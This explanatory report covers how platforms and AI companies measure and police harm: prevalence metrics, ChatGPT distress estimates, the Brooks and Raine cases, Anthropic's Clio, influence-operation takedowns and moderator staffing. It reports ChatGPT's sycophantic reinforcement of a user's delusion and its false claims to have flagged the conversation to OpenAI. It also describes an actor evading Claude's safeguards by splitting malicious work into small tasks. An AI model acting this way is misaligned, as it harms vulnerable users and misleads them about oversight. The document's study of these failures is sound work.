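The number of removals is a poor measure of how much harmful material remains online. Suppose users post 1,000 harmful videos one month and a platform removes 500 of them. The next month, users post 3,000 and the platform removes 1,200. Removals have more than doubled, but the number of harmful videos left online has risen from 500 to 1,800. A fall in removals is also hard to interpret, because users may be posting fewer harmful videos or the platform may have stopped looking for them.

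According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them. Neither number shows how many scam advertisements people saw. Facebook (2021) had called prevalence its most important measure for this reason.

Prevalence has weaknesses too. It can be low overall even when it is high for a few people. If 0.2% of all views show violent content but 1% of users account for all of those views, violent content could make up a fifth of what those users see. Meta's measure also treats every view as equally harmful, although a threat may do most of its damage when the intended victim reads it.

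Prevalence also leaves out private messages on Messenger and Instagram. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* cites an internal Meta survey in which 60.1% of Instagram users who had been bullied said it happened in chats or direct messages. People could name more than one place, so some had also seen bullying elsewhere.

A company counts violations against its own rules, so prevalence can change when the rules do. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's violative view rate in early 2025. When YouTube introduced the measure, the NZ Herald pointed out that it relied on the company's own rulings, which no independent auditor had checked.

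Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A company that relied on reports alone could therefore miss changes in what people were seeing.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It wrote detailed guides to how such distress appears in conversations, consulted outside clinicians about its definitions, and then looked for these signs in real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

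| Possible sign | Weekly users | People per week | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.05%* |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.03% |

*This figure also includes less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The rows can't be added together because some people show more than one sign. The figures are estimates of possible signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to a person's distress.

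OpenAI called these estimates initial and warned that they might change materially and that small differences in measurement could have a large effect. Its post does not include error rates for its detection system or a range around each estimate. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users who showed no signs of psychosis or mania, those mistakes would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the table. The true number would also include anyone the system missed. OpenAI also said that later measurements might not be directly comparable, so a higher or lower figure could reflect a new method rather than a change in users.

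Meta's prevalence figures are estimates of how much violating content people see despite its enforcement, while OpenAI's percentages cover distressed users whether ChatGPT answered them well or badly. To estimate how much harm gets through, OpenAI would also need to know how often ChatGPT answers these users badly.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about suicide or severe mental health symptoms, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the rates in ordinary use before and after the update, so the 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

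OpenAI tested an updated ChatGPT model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found 91% of its replies satisfactory, up from 77% for the previous model. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Experts also don't always agree on what counts as a failure, and clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

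### Meta's attempt to make fewer mistakes

Meta's policy change in January 2025 was a large test of the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said there had been "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Meta would aim its automated filters at illegal content and severe violations, leave less severe violations for users to report, and require more confidence before removing anything. It also dropped some restrictions on what people could say about subjects such as immigration and gender.

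Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that in December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that 10% to 20% of these actions might be mistakes, excluding large-scale spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, Meta had cut its mistakes in the United States by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

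Fewer mistakes do not necessarily mean better decisions. Meta was also acting on less content in many policy areas, and a company that halves its removals at the same precision will halve its mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes the reverse case, in which more removals at the same precision mean more mistakes.

Precision is a better measure of accuracy. Meta estimates it by having people check a sample of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

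Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is close to a false alarm rate, since nearly all content is harmless. But people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion would be 100 million wrongful removals.

On the other side of the trade-off, Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed about the same. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

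| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected labeling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

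The share roughly tripled, but we can't attribute the whole increase to the new policy. Meta changed how reviewers labeled the samples in 2025, and in March 2026 it said its next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence. The rise in early 2025 is better evidence of a trade-off because Meta attributed part of it to the effort to reduce mistakes. The fall at the end of 2025 also suggests that detection settings affect how much violent content people see.

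A better classifier can ease the trade-off between missing harm and raising false alarms. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited language models it had deployed to find violations its other systems missed. Facebook's overall precision was about 91% at the end of this period, so there is no sign that mistakes increased much, although an overall figure could miss a change in one category.

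Critics thought Meta was presenting weaker protection as progress. Social Media Today argued that more people were seeing potentially harmful content that Meta's systems could have detected and removed. The violent content figures give this some support, but prevalence elsewhere was mostly stable. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* objected that Meta would no longer look for hate speech and targeted harassment itself. The people being harassed may then have to see the abuse and report it before Meta acts.

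After Meta relaxed its hate speech rules, the campaign organizations UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed 7,000 users from groups the rules are meant to protect. Most felt less safe than before the change, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. The organizations opposed the new policy, and their survey can't show how much abuse there was across all users. Meta's prevalence figures can't settle whether abuse increased either, because a rise in abuse against a small group may barely change a worldwide average, and posts that the relaxed rules now allow don't count as violations however many people see them.

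## Harms that show only across many messages or many accounts

A company can judge every message correctly and still miss some harms, because no single message contains them. A chatbot may agree with a person's mistaken idea, then with a slightly bigger one, until weeks later the person believes they have to save the world. Organized misuse can be just as hard to see, because someone who wants to fake public support for a politician can divide the work among many accounts and use each one to request only a few cheerful posts.

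To find such harms, a company has to count or compare items. Counting can also reduce false alarms. Suppose each harmless user sends a chatbot 200 messages a week, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. (These numbers are invented.) If the company reviews everyone with at least one flag, it will review about 18% of harmless users every week. If it waits for five flags in a week, and the mistakes are independent, it will review only about two harmless users in a million. It would still review someone who sets off 20 flags a week.

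In practice, a classifier's mistakes tend to cluster on the same people, so a counting rule would flag more harmless people than this calculation suggests. Counting also doesn't help with a harm that no classifier is built to detect.

### Distress that OpenAI was not looking for

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails first alerted the company to the new behavior. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

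OpenAI had an investigations team at the time, but it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so its first warning depended on enthusiastic users writing to the chief executive.

The Times identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine others ended up in the hospital. Cases that reporters collect can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI did not publish estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress until that October.

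OpenAI had reasons to look earlier. In 2020, its model powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and some users came to depend on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She had tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

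OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also studied users' emotional well-being in the fall of 2024. They analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But a company can measure hours of use without reading conversations, and this could help it decide where to look for harm.

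OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. It also encourages breaks during long sessions and can alert parents if a child indicates a plan to self-harm. In October 2025, psychiatrists at a Stanford lab and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o had. The lab's director, Nina Vasan, said it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged that summer that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and said it had since made them more reliable.

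### Allan Brooks and the report that nobody received

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in a conversation with ChatGPT that convinced him he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He came to believe the mathematics could bring down the internet and that he had to warn people. The conversation took about 300 hours, or 14 hours a day, and contained more than a million words. Brooks eventually stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

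Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what he found. When Brooks realized that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, he tried to report it in the chat. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" and later that it had submitted several critical flags. The replies were so insistent that Adler, despite his four years at OpenAI, wondered whether the company had given ChatGPT a way to report conversations. When he asked, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this.

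ChatGPT also had no access to the system that flags conversations, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. Its statements about flags were therefore hallucinations. They are particularly harmful to monitoring because a person who thinks they have already reported a problem may not report it again.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. His messages supplied context that a classifier lacks. But according to Adler, the replies were mostly generic or beside the point, with advice on personalization settings, and nobody passed the case to the trust and safety team.

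Adler also tested whether software could have caught the problem. Earlier that year, OpenAI and MIT had released classifiers for detecting signs of unhealthy emotional involvement in conversations. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*). Futurism reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

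Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to its safety process. The test supports the claim about detection well. It is harder for outsiders to check whether the tools were connected, though OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its product. Before using them to trigger a review, OpenAI would also have to know how often ordinary conversations score as high, since someone planning a birthday party may also get unwavering agreement without being harmed.

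OpenAI replied that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Adler also suggested staffing support teams properly and nudging users to start a new chat when the current one gets long. A new chat helps because everything in a conversation influences the next reply, so weeks of agreement can make further agreement more likely.

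### The flagged messages in the Raine lawsuit

In Brooks's case, nobody may have been measuring the right thing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company had measured the danger and failed to act.

The *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 that scored above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could analyze whole conversations for signs of a crisis, but that its systems never stopped one with Raine.

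If these numbers are correct, a company that looks only at individual scores can miss a great deal. A rule that acted on scores above 90% would have ignored 94% of the flagged messages, while a weekly count would have shown roughly a sevenfold increase or more. According to the complaint, the last image Raine uploaded, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0% for self-harm. A human reader who had seen the preceding months of conversation would have understood what it meant.

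OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, saying that a full reading of the chat history shows Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that he had shown for several years before he used it.

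Both sides' counts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still respond in much the same way as warning signs accumulate. The flags alone can't establish whether ChatGPT caused the death. Whether their rising number should have led to something more, such as a review by trained staff, is a separate question.

### Carrying a warning from one conversation to the next

Sometimes a person reveals the danger in one conversation and makes the risky request in another. For example, someone might say on Monday that they want to die, then ask on Thursday about the effects of a medicine. The question may look ordinary if the model has no record of the earlier conversation.

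OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can then use the note in a later conversation, for example to refuse to give dangerous details or to steer the person toward help. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It says they are not meant to personalize ChatGPT or serve as general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should matter.

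OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that build up within one long conversation. The company tested both changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Where the warning signs appeared | Improvement for suicide and self-harm | Improvement for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
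| In separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI reported the improvements without giving the rates before and after, as it did with its earlier GPT-5 figures. It also ran the tests itself on deliberately difficult cases, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT now responds safely in ordinary use.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect otherwise harmless conversations. If a summary records a line from a user's short story as a confession, ChatGPT may be needlessly cautious with that user for as long as the summary lasts. However, OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

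As of May 2026, this work covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A summary limited to those subjects might have contained nothing useful in Brooks's case until he described his own distress, because his delusion involved mathematics and the internet.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

A company that doesn't know what to look for can group similar conversations and see what turns up. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this for Claude, its chatbot, without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

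1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Clio also records facts such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A method called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups.
4. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without personal details.
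5. Clio discards groups that include too few accounts or too few conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, which staff can explore on a map.

In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The program starts with k center points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats. It is trying to minimize

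Σ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and c(xᵢ) is the center of its group. Nobody has to define a category in advance, so a group can form around a use that the company never expected.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a company can afford to repeat it often.

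Clio found several kinds of organized misuse. One large group of accounts was used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators determined that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Another group of accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were being used to resell access to Claude.

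Anthropic used the same method to look for mistakes by its safety classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and staff compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, staff found that the classifiers had raised false alarms about résumés, computer security questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

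This comparison uses the Claude model's rating as the correct answer, so it can reveal mistakes that only the classifiers make, but not mistakes they share with the model.

### What Clio hides

The minimum group size protects users but also limits what Clio can find. If one person has 500 conversations about the same delusion, Clio discards the group because all the conversations come from one account. If hundreds of people have similar conversations, a group about astonishing scientific discoveries could appear on the map even if nobody thought to search for delusions. Clio is therefore better suited to discovering that a problem like Brooks's exists than to identifying him as an individual user. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

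Anthropic applies Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check when it studies how people use Claude, but drops both when it runs Clio to enforce its rules. The enforcement results can be traced to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorized staff may see them. Authorized reviewers may also read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not take automated action based only on Clio's groups.

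Even the research version of Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy, the best-known such guarantee, puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output. Tamkin and colleagues say it is difficult to apply to a system that writes free text. Clio instead uses several imperfect layers of privacy protection. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the resulting groups contained private information.

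*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from systems like Clio, describes the last of these layers. A language model grades each summary from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (contains only general details). Tamkin and colleagues recognize that, because language models perform most of the steps, a later step may miss the same detail that an earlier one failed to remove.

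Anthropic later added hierarchical summarization, which summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This makes it easier to see when a series of harmless-looking steps is part of one harmful project. Anthropic has used it with Clio and classifiers to find and ban networks of accounts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also looks for misuse across related requests.

### From the first lead to a ban

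Once investigators identify a group of suspicious accounts, they still have to find out what the accounts are doing, whether the same people control them, and what is happening outside the chatbot. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it focuses on patterns of behavior "rather than isolated model interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. By then, the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

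OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) gives an unusually detailed example. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts and connected them to ChatGPT accounts whose operators wrote in Russian but mostly asked for comments in English. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they spoke Russian, and they used virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia.

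Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community and gave an address in Israel. A request to write a LinkedIn post about a think tank's article is ordinary, so the investigators had to examine the think tank itself. They checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The site credited one of these, an article on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Another page called Germany's governing parties the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so the text was probably a machine translation.

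The website also ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. OpenAI's models had not written the articles or the country reports. OpenAI could have read every ChatGPT conversation in the case and still not known that the institute's research was copied.

The accounts led to other parts of the campaign. One operator had ChatGPT write German posts for a Telegram channel that criticized Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at several countries and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings.

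OpenAI says the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it could not determine how the operators were connected to the institute or to a few people in Israel who may have represented it. Most of the social media posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The Breakout Scale sorts influence campaigns into six categories by how far they spread. OpenAI put this campaign at the lower end of the third category, which covers campaigns that operate on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

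### How other investigations begin

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar routine. The first lead can come from Anthropic's own tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners or public information. Investigators then work out what the accounts are doing and, if they can, who is behind them. Anthropic bans the accounts, improves its detection and shares what it has learned where relevant.

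Four influence operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how much the leads vary.

| Operation | First lead | Pattern that gave it away or tied it together |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic's own investigations | One program requested the same fixed batches of content through 29 accounts |
| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Batches of exactly 50 posts, with the same template used to advertise shops |
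| Pro-Russian messaging in the Central African Republic | A tip from the groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner | Reused templates and standing instructions |
| About 70 fake news websites | Anthropic's continuing investigations in the region | Shared hosting, and nearly identical articles published within three minutes |

The Bangladesh case shows why a limit on each account is not enough. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that asked for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. The person produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Rotating accounts made each one less conspicuous, but investigators could easily recognize the fixed batches once they compared the accounts. Anthropic expects the person to return with new accounts, so it built detection around this pattern.

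Seventy websites posed as independent local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced them to one Claude account and a French advertising agency. It found little sign that real readers engaged with most of the articles.

Some users divide a harmful project into small requests rather than among accounts. One Iranian actor in the same report did both, using accounts under 16 separate organizations to build software for stealing data. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke the work into ordinary-looking programming tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

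A ban can also come too late. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local computers with a different AI model, so the ban did not affect it.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. Such reports also cover only operations a company caught. They are good evidence of what investigators can find and how, but they can't show what share of organized misuse goes unnoticed.

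### Sharing signals between companies

An operation may use one company's model for text, another's for images and several platforms for publishing. The Bangladesh operation, for example, wrote image prompts with Claude, which could not generate images. OpenAI reported the same trend in October 2025, citing a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Each company sees only its own part unless another company shares information, as OpenAI did in the Kenya case.

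The most developed sharing program is Lantern, which deals with child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023. According to the group's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, a company that finds abuse on its own service first acts on it there and can then upload a signal, such as a web address or an account name, with a tag for the kind of abuse. Other members compare the signal with activity on their services, investigate any match and act only if they find a violation of their own rules.

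In one case, police asked Meta for information about a man suspected of producing and distributing abuse material. Meta found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services, and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. A payment between two adults reveals little by itself, and the Tech Coalition says these would have been difficult to recognize without Meta's information. Microsoft acted against several related Xbox accounts, and the wider police investigation led to multiple arrests.

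By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, three of them financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year.

| Signal | Number in 2025 | Share | What another company can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58.4% | Posts or messages that link to the same page |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% | Copies of the same image or video |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% | Searches or requests that use the same terms |
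| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% | Other accounts belonging to the same person |

About 96% of the signals were web addresses or hashes, which mostly help companies find known material. Account information is scarcer but can connect a person's activity on different services. Web addresses can also lead to larger investigations. In an early trial, the file-hosting company MEGA shared links it had already removed, and Meta used them to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles and pages and Instagram accounts (Meta, 2023).

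Members reported that signals shared through Lantern led to action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025, in addition to those that the company sharing the signal had removed. This is a minimum, because reporting results is voluntary and only 26 companies contributed. Members shared nearly half of the signals in Lantern's history in 2025, but that year accounted for only 19% of the accounts they had acted on since the launch.

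Companies track results differently, so the drop doesn't prove that Lantern has become less effective. But the Tech Coalition itself describes problems that could contribute to the drop. Members have been sharing less account information, and some signals concern old activity that other companies have already dealt with. Only five members used the automated connection in 2025, while 22 worked through the website.

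Sharing can also spread a mistake. If one company wrongly accuses someone, others may investigate the same person, and a bank may close an account they need. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, says members should act on a signal only after checking it sufficiently. Small companies often lack the staff to do this, yet they may need the signals most. BSR also found that offenders may move to smaller platforms because larger ones have better-resourced safety teams.

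AI companies had played little part in Lantern's work on AI-generated abuse by the end of 2025. Members submitted 5,641 signals about AI-related content that year, up from 327 in 2024, but all were web addresses shared by social media companies. Most led to "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI products and start a working group on which signals they should share.

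## The people who review flagged content

Large platforms automate most of their enforcement, but people still write the rules, check the software for mistakes and judge the cases it handles badly. AI providers need people for the same jobs, and a single case can involve months of conversation.

### Who can decide what

Job titles and lines of authority differ from company to company, but the work usually divides roughly like this.

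| Role | Main work | Usual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writers | Define violations and write reviewers' instructions | Can change the rules, often with an executive's approval |
| Detection engineers | Build classifiers and set thresholds | Can change what programs flag or remove |
| First-line reviewers | Judge flagged items one at a time | Can remove a post or penalize an account under set rules, and escalate unusual cases |
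| Specialist investigators | Trace fraud, influence operations and other organized abuse | Can often ban accounts, but only recommend changes to the product |
| On-call incident staff | Respond when harm suddenly rises or a release goes wrong | Can switch off a feature or start a rollback, within agreed limits |
| Product teams | Build and run features | Can change the product |
| Senior executives | Settle disputes and politically sensitive cases | Can overrule the others |

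First-line reviewers often work for outsourcing firms. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report from New York University's business school, Barrett (2020) argued that outsourcing had marginalized moderators and that platforms should employ them directly. A reviewer in Nairobi may notice that a rule is failing before the policy writers in California do, but can usually tell only a supervisor at the outsourcing firm.

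OpenAI gives more power to the small team that reads conversations about possible violence. This team can ban accounts itself, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. Deciding whether to call the police is harder, and has caused a dispute at OpenAI over who overruled whom.

Specialist investigators tend to come from research and intelligence analysis. Speakers at a June 2026 event held by OpenAI (2026) included Ben Nimmo, who co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), and Albert Zhang, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who now looks for misuse by groups in China. Their experience helps with cases like the one in OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025), in which the company banned accounts that had mass-produced posts criticizing a Taiwanese influencer and drafted internal performance reviews. A first-line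 reviewer might see a request for help with a performance review as ordinary paperwork, but an investigator would see it as a possible sign of an organization with managers and targets.

People who find a problem often can't fix it. After OpenAI's study with MIT of heavy ChatGPT use, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

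In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and one executive was to take charge of both the research and safety teams (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). This could help the company retrain a model sooner after finding a problem. It could also leave safety staff without their own leader when a safety concern would delay a research project.

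On platforms, who reviews a post can depend on who posted it. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that a Facebook program called cross-check gave millions of prominent users extra review before the company enforced its rules against them. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds, found in 2022 that cross-check decisions took more than five days on average, during which a harmful post could stay up. The board can overturn Meta's decision on a particular post, but it can only recommend changes to the rules.

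### How many reviewers companies have

The best public figures come from Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they assign to each official EU language and to describe those moderators' qualifications, training and support (DFRLab, *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*, 2023).

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, none of them dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Its latest report lists 3,738, or 41% fewer, although the number rose by 64 in the most recent half-year. Social Media Today also reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. In October 2024, the company put the automated share at 80% worldwide. The two percentages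 may not cover the same regions or content, but the staffing and automation figures both suggest that TikTok now relies less on people.

TikTok has also cut jobs office by office. In 2025, it planned to replace about 150 trust and safety staff in Berlin, who went on strike, and put hundreds of similar jobs in Britain at risk. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer locations and making more use of AI. Some of the work was to go to outside contractors rather than to AI.

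At X, the largest cuts came from the general layoffs that followed Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained figures showing how unevenly they fell by May 2023:

| Staff at X, worldwide | Before the purchase | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
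| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X kept most of the people who reviewed posts but lost four-fifths of the engineers who could improve the systems those reviewers used. Anyone counting only moderators would have missed this cut, which was the most severe.

One of X's first reports under the Digital Services Act listed 2,294 moderators for the EU, or about one for every 50,000 of its 115 million users there. Fewer than 10% worked primarily in a language other than English, according to the Daily Dot. X had 81 moderators for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and two for Italian.

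Other platforms have similar gaps. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compared six companies' moderator numbers with estimates of how much people post in each language. Smaller platforms left millions of EU users with no moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content.

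Comparisons between platforms need care. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a network of groups that combat online hate, found that the reports vary considerably in completeness. Some moderators also have no assigned language. In 2024, TikTok added people to this group while reducing its English, French and German teams, so a smaller French team didn't necessarily mean that fewer people could review French videos.

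Meta said in the early 2020s that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security, including about 15,000 reviewers. In 2025, its contractor in Barcelona cut about 2,000 jobs after losing Meta's work, which Meta said it had moved to other sites. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would shift more enforcement to AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors.

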